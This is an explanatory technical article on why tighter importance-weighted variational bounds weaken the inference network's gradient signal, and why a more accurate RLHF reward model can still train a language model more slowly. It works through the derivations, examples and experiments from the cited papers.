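# Why tighter variational bounds and more accurate reward models can both give a worse optimisation signal

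## Importance-weighted bounds, reward models and the gradients they supply

In machine learning, a surrogate objective is a tractable quantity that a training procedure optimises in place of the real target. A variational bound, for example, stands in for the probability that a statistical model gives to its data, and a reward model stands in for people's judgements of what a language model writes. A closer match to the target can make either surrogate worse for training, although practitioners usually assume it helps and grade both surrogates by it. *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) showed that tightening a variational bound can degrade the training of one of the two networks that depend on it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can train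 a language model more slowly than an inaccurate one.

### Latent-variable models and the evidence lower bound

A latent-variable model explains each data point $x$, such as an image of a handwritten digit, by a hidden cause $z$, a list of numbers that might encode which digit it is, its slant and its stroke thickness. The model draws $z$ from a simple distribution $p(z)$, then draws $x$ from a distribution that the generative network, a neural network with parameters $\theta$, computes from $z$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the log-probability of the data, $\log p_\theta(x)$, averaged over the training set.

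The trouble is that $p_\theta(x)$ adds up the contributions of every possible hidden cause:

$$p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x,z)\,dz .$$

The integral has no closed form because it contains a neural network, and $z$ has too many dimensions for a grid. The simpler of the two models trained on digits in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2015) has 50 hidden dimensions, so a grid with ten points along each would require $10^{50}$ evaluations per image. Sampling $z$ from $p(z)$ is little better, since most samples are unrelated to the image.

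A second network supplies better guesses. The inference network, with parameters $\phi$, takes $x$ and returns a distribution $q_\phi(z|x)$ over the hidden causes likely to have produced it. Each sampled $z$ then gets an importance weight,

$$w = \frac{p_\theta(x,z)}{q_\phi(z|x)} .$$

The division corrects for the uneven sampling, so the average weight is exactly $p_\theta(x)$. And because the logarithm is concave, the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality):

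$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}[\log w] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}[w] = \log p_\theta(x) .$$

The left-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, "evidence" being another name for $p_\theta(x)$. It is easy to estimate: draw a $z$ and compute $\log w$. A model that trains both networks on this bound is a variational autoencoder. The size of the gap follows from splitting $p_\theta(x,z)$ into $p_\theta(x)\,p_\theta(z|x)$:

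$$\log p_\theta(x) - \text{ELBO} = \text{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)\big) .$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero only when the two are the same. Here it compares the distribution over causes that the inference network guesses with the posterior $p_\theta(z|x)$, the correct distribution over causes given the image.

The inference network's parameters $\phi$ do not appear in the target $\log p_\theta(x)$, so adjusting them changes only the gap between the target and the ELBO. Adjusting the generative network's parameters $\theta$ changes both the target and the gap, so the ELBO may rise because the model fits the data better or merely because its posteriors are easier to approximate. Burda and colleagues thought the ELBO too strict because it heavily penalises any sampled $z$ that explains the image badly, and so pushes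 the generative network towards simple posteriors. They argued that an inference network that put only a fifth of its samples in the region of high posterior probability might still be good enough for accurate inference.

### Averaging the weights inside the logarithm

Their remedy was to draw $K$ hidden causes instead of one and average the weights before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_K = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\left[\log \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}{K}\right] .$$

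Here $w_k$ is the importance weight of the $k$-th hidden cause, and the inference network draws all $K$ hidden causes independently. The importance-weighted bound $\mathcal{L}_K$ equals the ELBO at $K=1$. For larger $K$ it is still a lower bound, by the same use of Jensen's inequality, but it is tighter. *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) gives the intuition: an average of many weights has the same mean as a single weight but puts less probability near zero, where the logarithm falls steeply.

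For example, suppose the weight is 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability. Its mean is $p_\theta(x)=1$, so the target $\log p_\theta(x)$ is 0. With $K=1$ the bound is −0.51. With $K=2$ the average weight is 1.0 half of the time and 0.2 or 1.8 otherwise, and the bound rises to −0.26.

Burda and colleagues proved that $\mathcal{L}_{K+1} \ge \mathcal{L}_K$ always holds, and that the bound approaches $\log p_\theta(x)$ as $K$ grows if the weights are bounded. The proof uses the fact that the mean of $K$ weights equals the average of the subset means over all subsets of size $m$. Moving the logarithm inside that outer average can only lower the result, and gives $\mathcal{L}_m$ in expectation.

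Early results favoured the tighter bound. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the one-layer model trained with $K=50$ reached a test negative log-likelihood of 84.78, against 86.76 for the ELBO with one sample (lower is better). Averaging 50 samples outside the logarithm reached only 86.35. This gives a steadier estimate of the same ELBO, whereas averaging inside the logarithm changes the bound. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, still introduces the method by its tighter bound.

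### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) addresses a different problem, which is that nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, although people can say which of two answers they prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one component of post-training, the set of methods that make a language model more useful after its initial training on raw text, and treats its reward signal as at best a proxy. The language model being trained is the policy, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, a distribution over outputs $y$ for each prompt $x$. Here $x$ is now a prompt rather than an image, and $\theta$ denotes the language model's parameters.

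RLHF begins by fitting a reward model $r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)$, which assigns each output a score. Annotators compare pairs of outputs for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model of choice, the probability that they prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r_{\text{RM}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{RM}}(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

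Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the best-fitting reward function is not in general unique unless we fix the score of some reference output (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*).

The theory assumes that preferences reflect a ground-truth reward $r_{\text{G}}$ that nobody can query directly. The reward model is a proxy for it, usually judged by ranking accuracy, the share of output pairs that it orders as the ground truth does. This is a weaker match than a variational bound provides. The ELBO never exceeds its target, and its gap has a known form, whereas a proxy reward can be above or below the ground-truth reward, and ranking accuracy ignores the sizes of the score differences.

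With the reward model in hand, training adjusts the policy to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{S}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)] - \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big] .$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is a set of training prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this step, usually after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In the ELBO, the KL divergence measures the error of the surrogate, whereas in RLHF designers add it as a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, to keep the policy near text that the model already writes well. Without this penalty, the model's text loses coherence, according to *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024).

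Exact evaluation is again infeasible, so training has to use samples. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (words and fragments of words), which allows more than $10^{510}$ different outputs of 100 tokens. The best possible policy has a simple formula, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)/\lambda)$, but computing its probabilities requires summing over all those outputs.

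### Estimating a gradient from samples

Both problems involve the gradient of an average, $\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{p(z;\theta)}[f(z)]$, where $\theta$ stands for whichever parameters are being trained, and these parameters shape the distribution that produces the samples. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys problems of this form. A gradient estimator is a random quantity, computed from samples, whose average is that gradient. For each parameter, the estimator's mean is the value that the average of repeated estimates would approach, and its standard deviation measures how far a single estimate typically lands from the mean. Averaging $N$ independent estimates leaves the mean unchanged and divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the absolute mean divided by the standard deviation. When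 it is close to zero, an update is about as likely to push the parameter the wrong way as the right way.

There are two main recipes. The score-function gradient puts the derivative on the probability of the sample, using the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[f(z)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(z;\theta)\big] .$$

The score-function estimator needs only the value of $f$, so it works when $z$ is text and $f$ is a black box. In reinforcement learning it is called REINFORCE. Methods built on it, called policy-gradient methods, sample an output and then raise its log-probability in proportion to its reward. To include the KL penalty, one subtracts $\lambda \log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ from the reward of each output.

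To compute the reparameterised gradient, one writes the sample $z$ as a smooth function of the parameters and some fixed noise, then differentiates $f$ through $z$. For a normal distribution, $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a standard normal. This requires a smooth $f$ and a continuous $z$, which suits the usual inference network. A language model emits discrete tokens, which can't be written as a smooth function of the parameters, so RLHF relies on score-function gradients.

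The two estimators can differ considerably in noise. Take $f(z)=z^2$, where $z$ is normal with mean $\mu = 1$ and variance 1. The exact gradient of the expected value of $f(z)$ with respect to $\mu$ is 2. The reparameterised estimate from one sample is $2z$, with a standard deviation of 2, while the score-function estimate is $z^2(z-1)$, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. Both are correct on average. However, Mohamed and colleagues show that the score-function estimator can be less noisy for sharply peaked functions.

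A cheap improvement is to subtract a constant $b$ from $f$. The mean stays the same, because $\nabla_\theta \log p$ averages to zero, and a well-chosen $b$ reduces the variance. In the example, setting $b$ to 2, the average of $f$, brings the standard deviation down from 5.5 to about 4.2. The subtracted term is a control variate. When $b$ is the policy's expected reward, what remains is the output's advantage. Two current methods estimate it from several outputs to the same prompt:

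- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to RLHF, subtracts from each output's reward the mean reward of the others.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation.

### Values, exact gradients and estimated gradients

A surrogate can be good or bad in its values, in its exact gradient, and in the gradient that training estimates from samples. Tightness and ranking accuracy both describe its values, and closeness in value does not guarantee closeness in slope. For example, the functions $g(u)$ and $g(u) + 0.01\sin(1000u)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes can differ by 10. Similarly, dividing every reward by 100 leaves ranking accuracy unchanged but makes the exact gradient of expected reward 100 times smaller.

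If the exact gradient is close to zero around the current parameters, the objective is flat there. Taking more samples does not fix this, because even a noiseless update would barely move the model. A larger learning rate may help if the noise has shrunk along with the gradient. If it has not, a larger step also magnifies the noise, and a better gradient estimate is needed.

Rainforth and colleagues found that raising $K$ in the importance-weighted bound typically helps the generative network but lowers the SNR of the inference network's gradient estimates. Their variability falls as $K$ grows, but the exact gradient shrinks faster.

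Razin and colleagues found that the RLHF objective is flat when the reward model gives nearly equal rewards to the outputs a policy is likely to produce, however accurately it ranks those outputs. A less accurate reward model whose rewards for those outputs differ more can raise the ground-truth reward faster, at least early in training. The paper's proofs assume exact gradients, so sampling noise cannot cause the slow training they describe.

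## Why a tighter importance-weighted bound weakens the inference network's gradient

The signal-to-noise ratio of the inference network's gradient estimate falls as $K$ grows because the exact gradient shrinks faster than the noise. Rainforth and colleagues derived both rates.

### The estimator and its signal-to-noise ratio

Their analysis covers gradient estimates of the form

$$\Delta_{M,K} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \nabla_{\theta,\phi} \log \hat{Z}_m, \qquad \hat{Z}_m = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{m,k} .$$

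The estimator averages $M$ independent gradients of $\log \hat{Z}_m$, where each $\hat{Z}_m$ is an average of $K$ importance weights, so it uses $MK$ samples in total. Raising $M$ only reduces the noise, while raising $K$ changes the objective and therefore its exact gradient. With $K=1$, the estimator is the ELBO gradient averaged over $M$ samples, and with $M=1$, it is the gradient that Burda and colleagues used to train their models.

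In this notation the SNR is

$$\text{SNR}_{M,K}(\phi) = \frac{\big|\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{M,K}(\phi)]\big|}{\sigma[\Delta_{M,K}(\phi)]} ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The same formula with $\theta$ in place of $\phi$ applies to the generative network. Variance alone is a poor guide to the quality of an estimate, because a gradient with a small mean needs proportionally small noise. A high SNR does not guarantee good training either, since the objective itself may be a bad one.

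### Where the rates come from

Write $Z$ for $p_\theta(x)$. The average weight $\hat{Z}$ has mean $Z$ and variance $\text{Var}[w]/K$. With infinitely many samples it equals $Z$ exactly, whatever guesses the inference network makes, so the bound no longer depends on $\phi$ and is completely flat in those parameters. At finite $K$ some slope remains. To find how much, and how it compares with the noise, expand the logarithm around $Z$:

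$$\log \hat{Z} = \log Z + \frac{\hat{Z}-Z}{Z} - \frac{(\hat{Z}-Z)^2}{2Z^2} + \dots$$

Now take the average of each term. The linear term averages to zero. The quadratic term averages to the variance of $\hat{Z}$ divided by $2Z^2$, which gives

$$\mathcal{L}_K = \log Z - \frac{\text{Var}[w]}{2KZ^2} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{K^2}\right) .$$

So for large $K$, the gap between the bound and its target is proportional to the variance of the weights divided by $K$. The approximation is rough when $K$ is small. For the weight that is 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability, the variance is 0.64 and the formula gives a gap of 0.16 for $K=2$, while the true gap is 0.26.

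The target $\log Z$ does not contain $\phi$, so differentiating with respect to $\phi$ leaves only the gap:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{M,K}(\phi)] = -\frac{\nabla_\phi \text{Var}[w]}{2KZ^2} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{K^2}\right) .$$

The noise comes mostly from the linear term, whose gradient is the average of $K$ independent copies of $\nabla_\phi w / Z$. Each copy has mean zero because $w$ has mean $Z$, which does not depend on $\phi$. The average of $K$ copies has a standard deviation of $\sigma[\nabla_\phi w]/(Z\sqrt{K})$, and averaging $M$ such estimates divides this by $\sqrt{M}$.

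The linear term therefore supplies nearly all of the noise and none of the signal. The signal comes from the quadratic term, which is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{K}$. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the first half of Rainforth and colleagues' Theorem 1:

$$\text{SNR}_{M,K}(\phi) \approx \sqrt{\frac{M}{K}}\;\frac{\big|\nabla_\phi \text{Var}[w]\big|}{2Z\,\sigma[\nabla_\phi w]} .$$

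For the generative network the calculation is the same except that $\log Z$ does depend on $\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{M,K}(\theta)] = \nabla_\theta \log Z - \frac{1}{2K}\nabla_\theta\!\left(\frac{\text{Var}[w]}{Z^2}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{1}{K^2}\right) .$$

As $K$ grows, this mean converges to $\nabla_\theta \log Z$, the gradient one would use if $p_\theta(x)$ were computable. The noise still falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so the SNR rises as $\sqrt{MK}$. However, a badly trained inference network can still harm the generative network, as *On Signal-to-Noise Ratio Issues in Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) points out.

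There is a shorter route to the same rates. The gradient of $\log \hat{Z}$ is a weighted average,

$$\nabla_{\theta,\phi} \log \hat{Z} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_k}{w_1 + \dots + w_K}\,\nabla_{\theta,\phi} \log w_k ,$$

which statisticians call a self-normalised importance-sampling estimate. Its bias falls as $1/K$ and its standard deviation as $1/\sqrt{K}$. For $\phi$, the quantity that this average approximates is exactly zero, as *On importance-weighted autoencoders* (2019) points out. The whole signal for the inference network is thus the bias of an estimate of zero, and more samples remove bias faster than they remove noise.

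Theorem 1 assumes that the first four moments of the weights and their gradients are finite. Daudel and Roueff (2024), in *Learning with Importance Weighted Variational Inference*, derived the same rates under weaker conditions, roughly that the weights and their gradients have finite variance and that the weights are not too often close to zero. *Importance Weighted Hierarchical Variational Inference* (2019) reports the same problem, a falling SNR, in a multi-sample bound different from that of Burda and colleagues.

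### A worked example

Suppose the gradient estimate for some parameter of the inference network has mean $1/K$ and standard deviation $2/\sqrt{K}$ when $M=1$. Its SNR is then $1/(2\sqrt{K})$.

| $K$ | Mean | Standard deviation | SNR | Chance of correct sign | $M$ needed for SNR of 1 | Total samples $MK$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 60% | 16 | 64 |
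| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 55% | 64 | 1,024 |
| 64 | 0.0156 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 52% | 256 | 16,384 |

Going from $K=1$ to $K=64$ cuts the standard deviation by a factor of eight but the mean by a factor of 64, so the change looks like an improvement only if one monitors the variance alone. Multiplying the learning rate by $K$ would restore the mean to 1 but raise the standard deviation to $2\sqrt{K}$, which is 16 at $K=64$.

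The fifth column assumes normally distributed noise and uses a formula from *Dissecting Adam* (2017), an analysis of the Adam optimiser. That assumption is reasonable for large $K$, since the dominant noise term is an average of $K$ independent quantities. At $K=64$ the direction of each update is nearly random. For any noise that is symmetric with a single peak, *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) gives a worst-case lower limit on the chance of a correct sign, which here is about 64% at $K=1$ and just under 52% at $K=64$. Noise with a sharp peak and heavy tails can give the correct sign more often than normal noise at the same SNR.

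Many small steps can still make progress when each is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but keeping the SNR fixed takes many more samples as $K$ grows. Averaging $M$ estimates multiplies the SNR by $\sqrt{M}$, so an SNR of 1 requires $M=4K$ estimates of $K$ samples each, or $4K^2$ samples in all. Averaging over a larger mini-batch of data points has the same effect as raising $M$.

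With a fixed sample budget, raising $K$ leaves fewer samples for $M$, which lowers the SNR. With 64 samples, the SNR in the example is 4 for $K=1$ and $M=64$, 0.5 for $K=M=8$, and 0.0625 for $K=64$ and $M=1$. Worse, the table shows that when $M$ is fixed at 1, raising $K$ makes the gradient less reliable even though it uses more samples in total.

### The direction of the gradient

The direction of the exact gradient also improves as $K$ grows. At large $K$, the inference network's gradient points towards lower variance of the weights, as follows from the formula for its mean. If that variance were zero, every weight would equal $p_\theta(x)$, so a single sample would be enough to compute it exactly. Rainforth and colleagues argue that reducing this variance is the right goal because the inference network's role during training is to help estimate $p_\theta(x)$.

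Their derivation assumes reparameterised gradients. Daudel, Tran and Zhang (2026), in *Control Variate Design for Score-Function Gradient Estimators in Importance-Weighted Variational Inference*, proved that the gradient has the same large-$K$ direction without that assumption, so the result also covers discrete hidden causes. (They also proved that the SNR of standard score-function estimators vanishes as $K$ grows.)

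Maximising the ELBO over $\phi$ instead minimises $\text{KL}(q_\phi\|p_\theta)$, which averages the mismatch over samples from $q_\phi$. Regions that the inference network rarely proposes therefore contribute little, even if they have high posterior probability. Suppose a hidden cause has two possible values, equally likely under the posterior, and the inference network proposes the second 1% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.64. If the network proposes the second value only 0.1% of the time, the divergence rises only to 0.69, but the variance of $w/Z$ jumps from about 24 to about 249, because the rare proposals now carry weights of 500 instead of 50. A gradient that reduces this variance therefore corrects the under-proposal much more strongly than the ELBO gradient does.

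In *Bures-Wasserstein Importance-Weighted Evidence Lower Bound*, Jiang, Matsubara and Tran (2026) report a case in which the tighter bound's better gradient direction gave a better fit. They fitted a single two-dimensional normal distribution to a target with four equally weighted peaks. With ordinary gradients, the ELBO fit collapsed onto one peak, while the fit with $K=5$ spread over all four. Averaged over ten runs, the squared error in the fitted covariance was 35.8 for the ELBO and 2.1 for $K=5$. The setup favoured the tighter bound because $K$ was small, the problem had only two dimensions, and a single normal distribution cannot match four peaks.

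If the inference network can represent the exact posterior, that posterior is the optimum for every $K$, since it makes both the KL divergence and the weight variance zero. The better direction helps most when the network cannot represent the exact posterior and when minimising the KL divergence and minimising the weight variance lead to different approximations.

Increasing $K$ therefore weakens the gradient signal but improves the objective, which at small $K$ tolerates neglected regions. Rainforth and colleagues suggest that an intermediate $K$ may be best. Theorem 1 does not determine its value, which depends on the model, the inference network and how many samples the compute budget allows.

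### The Gaussian experiment

To test the rates at realistic values of $K$, Rainforth and colleagues used a model simple enough to solve by hand. The hidden cause $z$ has 20 dimensions and a normal distribution with unit variance and mean $\mu$, which is the generative network's only set of parameters. The data point $x$ is $z$ plus standard normal noise. The inference network samples $z$ from a normal distribution with mean $Ax+b$ and variance $2/3$, with a trainable matrix $A$ and vector $b$. The true posterior has variance $1/2$, so the inference network can match the posterior's mean but not its variance.

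They generated 1,024 data points and moved each parameter away from its optimum by a small random amount with standard deviation 0.01. At these parameter values, they computed 10,000 gradient estimates for each setting of $M$ and $K$, increasing $K$ with $M=1$ and increasing $M$ with $K=1$.

The results for the inference network closely matched the theory. The SNR for $b$ fell as $1/\sqrt{K}$ and rose as $\sqrt{M}$, even down to $K=M=1$, although the theorem guarantees the rate in $K$ only for large $K$. At large $K$, positive and negative gradient estimates were about equally common. The decline in the SNR is more informative than its absolute level, because the exact gradient is zero at an optimum and any noisy estimate near an optimum has a low SNR.

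The generative network's SNR first fell as $K$ increased, then rose, and by $K=1000$ the signal was very clear. The dip follows from the formula for the mean. At the test point, the gradient of the ELBO with respect to $\mu$ had the opposite sign to $\nabla_\mu \log Z$ and was larger in magnitude, so the mean had to pass through zero as $K$ increased. If the mean were $0.1 - 1/K$, it would be $-0.9$ at $K=1$, zero at $K=10$ and close to 0.1 at $K=1000$. The SNR would be zero at $K=10$, even though the estimates there would be better than at $K=1$, where the gradient points the wrong way.

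For this reason Rainforth and colleagues also measured the typical distance between the estimates and $\nabla_\mu \log Z$. This error fell steadily as $K$ grew. Raising $M$ at $K=1$ had almost no effect on the error, because averaging more ELBO gradients gives a more precise estimate of the ELBO's gradient, which differs from $\nabla_\mu \log Z$.

The SNR treats each parameter separately, and a gradient could in principle be noisy in every coordinate and still point roughly the right way overall. The directional SNR addresses this. Let $u$ be the exact gradient scaled to length 1. Each estimate splits into a part parallel to $u$ and a part perpendicular to it:

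$$\text{DSNR}_{M,K} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\|\Delta_{\parallel}\|}{\|\Delta_{\perp}\|}\right], \qquad \Delta_{\parallel} = (\Delta_{M,K}^{\top}u)\,u, \qquad \Delta_{\perp} = \Delta_{M,K} - \Delta_{\parallel} .$$

A perfect estimate has an infinite directional SNR. A random vector is useless as an estimate but still has some component along $u$, so its directional SNR is above zero, averaging about 0.19 in 20 dimensions. As $K$ grew, the directional SNR of the inference network's gradient fell to the level of a random vector.

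This measure compares gradient estimates at each $K$ with the exact gradient at that same $K$, so it doesn't count the better objective at large $K$ as an advantage. Rainforth and colleagues therefore repeated the test with $u$ fixed to the direction of the exact gradient at $K=1000$. This version favours large $K$, since a gradient estimate at small $K$ is now biased as well as noisy. Raising $K$ still made the inference network's estimates worse. Raising $M$ at $K=1$ improved them at first, but further averaging stopped helping once the bias dominated. For the generative network, raising $K$ steadily improved the estimates, while raising $M$ had little effect.

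In this model, then, the increase in noise outweighed the improvement in direction. But two features of the test limit this conclusion. First, the directional SNR ignores sign, so an estimate that points exactly away from $u$ scores as well as one that points along it. Rainforth and colleagues also note that the measure does not settle which estimator trains best, because a large bias may do more damage than a large variance. Second, the model gives the tighter bounds little chance to show an advantage. The optimal $A$ and $b$ are the same for every $K$, so the ELBO and the tighter bounds differ only in the path they take to that optimum.

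When the whole model was trained with Adam, $K=1$ and $M=1000$ gave the best parameters for the inference network and, more surprisingly, for the generative network too. One reason is that the ELBO has the same optimum as $\log p_\theta(x)$ in this model, so its looseness does not change the optimal parameters. Most models lack this property, and Burda and colleagues' results on digits show that a loose bound can make the generative network considerably worse.

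### Inference networks that fit badly

Theorem 1 holds the parameters fixed and lets $K$ grow. How large $K$ must be before the predicted rate holds depends on how much the weights vary, which depends on how badly the inference network fits the posterior.

Rainforth and colleagues tested this by moving the parameters of the Gaussian model much further from their optimum, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.01, and widening the inference network's proposals. The inference network's SNR still fell as $K$ increased, but only slowly, and the rates in Theorem 1 no longer described the results.

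A calculation by Daudel and Roueff makes it possible to see why. They took a posterior and an inference network that are both normal with unit variance in $d$ dimensions, with means that differ by $\epsilon$ in every dimension. At $K=1$ the SNR for each coordinate of the mean is exactly $\epsilon$. For large $K$, with $M=1$, it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\;\frac{\epsilon\,e^{d\epsilon^2/2}}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}} .$$

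With $\epsilon=0.2$ and $d=10$, the formula gives $0.24/\sqrt{K}$, which is close to the true value of 0.2 at $K=1$. With $d=100$, it gives $1.45/\sqrt{K}$, which is about seven times the true value at $K=1$ and does not drop below 0.2 until $K$ exceeds 52. In the paper's simulations, which went up to $K=32{,}768$, the formula matched the measured SNR in 10 dimensions but not in 100.

They also studied the case where $K$ and the KL divergence between inference network and posterior grow together, assuming that the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed and that some further conditions hold. If $K$ grows more slowly than the exponential of that divergence, the SNR reverts to its value at $K=1$, because one weight is much larger than all the others and the weighted average amounts to a single sample. For example, with $d=100$ and $\epsilon=1$ the divergence is 50, so the threshold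 is $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$.

When the inference network is very poor, as it may be at the start of training, a large $K$ does the gradient little harm, but the extra samples are mostly wasted. The gradient then behaves like the ELBO's and improves the fit, which lowers the threshold. Daudel and Roueff recommend $K=1$ early in training and a larger $K$ once the fit is good. This advice needs care with the inference network's ordinary reparameterised gradient, because the $1/\sqrt{K}$ decline also sets in when the fit is good. Alternatives such as the doubly reparameterised gradient, which estimates the same quantity with less noise, avoid the decline.

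### Neural networks trained on digits

The Gaussian model has no neural networks, so Rainforth and colleagues also measured the SNR while training on MNIST, using the architecture of Burda and colleagues and 64 importance weights per image. At several points in training, they estimated the SNR for 20 randomly chosen parameters in each layer of the inference network. The SNR was low with all 64 samples inside the logarithm ($K=64$, $M=1$) and higher for the variants they proposed, MIWAE, PIWAE and CIWAE, which use the same 64 importance weights in other ways. This experiment measured the SNR during real training instead of at a single point near an optimum, and its inference network cannot represent the posterior exactly.

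The networks were small. M'Charrak, Růžička and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the models in a replication study, and their version has 425,284 trainable parameters. They trained each method once and obtained similar but not identical results. They compared the methods by bound values and image quality and did not measure the SNR. The derivation of Theorem 1 does not depend on the size of the networks, but the factor that multiplies $\sqrt{M/K}$ depends on the model, and experiments at this scale give little idea of its value in a much larger one.

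## Whether the fault lies in the bound or in the gradient estimator

Theorem 1 applies to one gradient estimator for one family of bounds. Tightness itself might harm the inference network, or the estimator might add noise that a better one would avoid. Researchers have tried looser bounds with the usual estimator, and better estimators for the same tight bound.

### Looser bounds for the inference network

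Rainforth and colleagues changed the objective but kept the ordinary reparameterised gradient. They compared three new methods with the standard one, IWAE, which puts all the importance weights for an image inside one logarithm. Every method used 64 weights per image.

The multiply importance-weighted autoencoder (MIWAE) averages $M$ separate bounds of $K$ weights each, so its gradient is $\Delta_{M,K}$ with $M$ and $K$ both above one. Its SNR should be higher than IWAE's for the same number of weights, by Theorem 1.

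The combination importance-weighted autoencoder (CIWAE) mixes in the ELBO with a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\beta\,\frac{\log w_1 + \dots + \log w_K}{K} \;+\; (1-\beta)\,\log\frac{w_1 + \dots + w_K}{K} .$$

The ELBO's gradient does not shrink as $K$ grows, so the SNR for $\phi$ eventually rises as $\sqrt{K}$. But at large $K$ the exact gradient is close to $\beta$ times the ELBO's, so training no longer follows the better direction given by the tight bound. M'Charrak and colleagues proposed learning $\beta$ during training instead of fixing it, but gradient ascent on the combined bound would push $\beta$ towards zero, because the importance-weighted bound is never below the ELBO.

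The partially importance-weighted autoencoder (PIWAE) gives each network its own objective. The generative network trains on all the weights in one logarithm, and the inference network trains on the MIWAE average:

$$\nabla_\theta \log\left(\frac{1}{MK}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{m,k}\right), \qquad \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nabla_\phi \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{m,k}\right) .$$

The table gives MNIST test results as means and standard deviations over four runs. PIWAE (4, 16) uses four groups of 16 weights for the inference network, and the VAE row uses the ELBO averaged over 64 samples. The log-likelihood is estimated with a 5,000-sample bound, and the last column is the difference between the first two scores.

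| Method | 64-sample bound | Estimated log-likelihood | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWAE | −86.11 ± 0.10 | −84.52 ± 0.02 | 1.59 |
| PIWAE (4, 16) | −85.68 ± 0.06 | −84.40 ± 0.17 | 1.27 |
| CIWAE, $\beta=0.05$ | −85.91 ± 0.11 | −84.57 ± 0.09 | 1.34 |
| VAE | −86.69 ± 0.08 | −86.21 ± 0.19 | 0.47 |

The first column matters most because the 64-sample bound is the objective IWAE trains on. IWAE scored 0.43 lower than PIWAE on this bound, so better parameters for that objective existed and IWAE's training did not find them. That points to the optimisation, and a low SNR is the most obvious possible cause. If IWAE had scored lower only on log-likelihood, the result could have meant that its bound was the wrong thing to maximise. The scores come from test images, so less overfitting by PIWAE could explain part of the difference, although training resampled the black and white pixels at random, which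 limits overfitting.

About three quarters of PIWAE's gain came from the smaller gap, and its advantage in log-likelihood was within the noise. MIWAE with $M=K=8$ also clearly beat IWAE on the 64-sample bound, but MIWAE's log-likelihood fell as $M$ rose, as one would expect if the generative network needs a tight bound.

The effective sample size fits this account less well. It is defined as $(\sum_k w_k)^2/\sum_k w_k^2$, which is 64 when all 64 weights are equal and close to 1 when a single weight dominates. It was much higher for MIWAE, CIWAE and the VAE than for IWAE, but PIWAE's was low too. The generative network affects both this measure and the gap, so neither isolates the quality of the inference network.

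### Removing or rewriting the noisy term

In *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives*, Tucker, Lawson and colleagues (2018) objected that a low SNR is a limitation of the gradient estimator and not necessarily of the bound. The exact gradient must shrink as $K$ grows, but an estimator's noise can shrink faster.

Their method builds on Roeder, Wu and Duvenaud (2017), in *Sticking the Landing*, who looked at how the parameters $\phi$ enter $\log w$. They move the sample $z$, and they also appear directly in the density $q_\phi$ that divides the weight. The reparameterised gradient therefore has two parts:

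$$\nabla_\phi \log w = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \log w}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \phi}}_{\text{path derivative}} - \underbrace{\frac{\partial \log q_\phi(z|x)}{\partial \phi}}_{\text{score}} .$$

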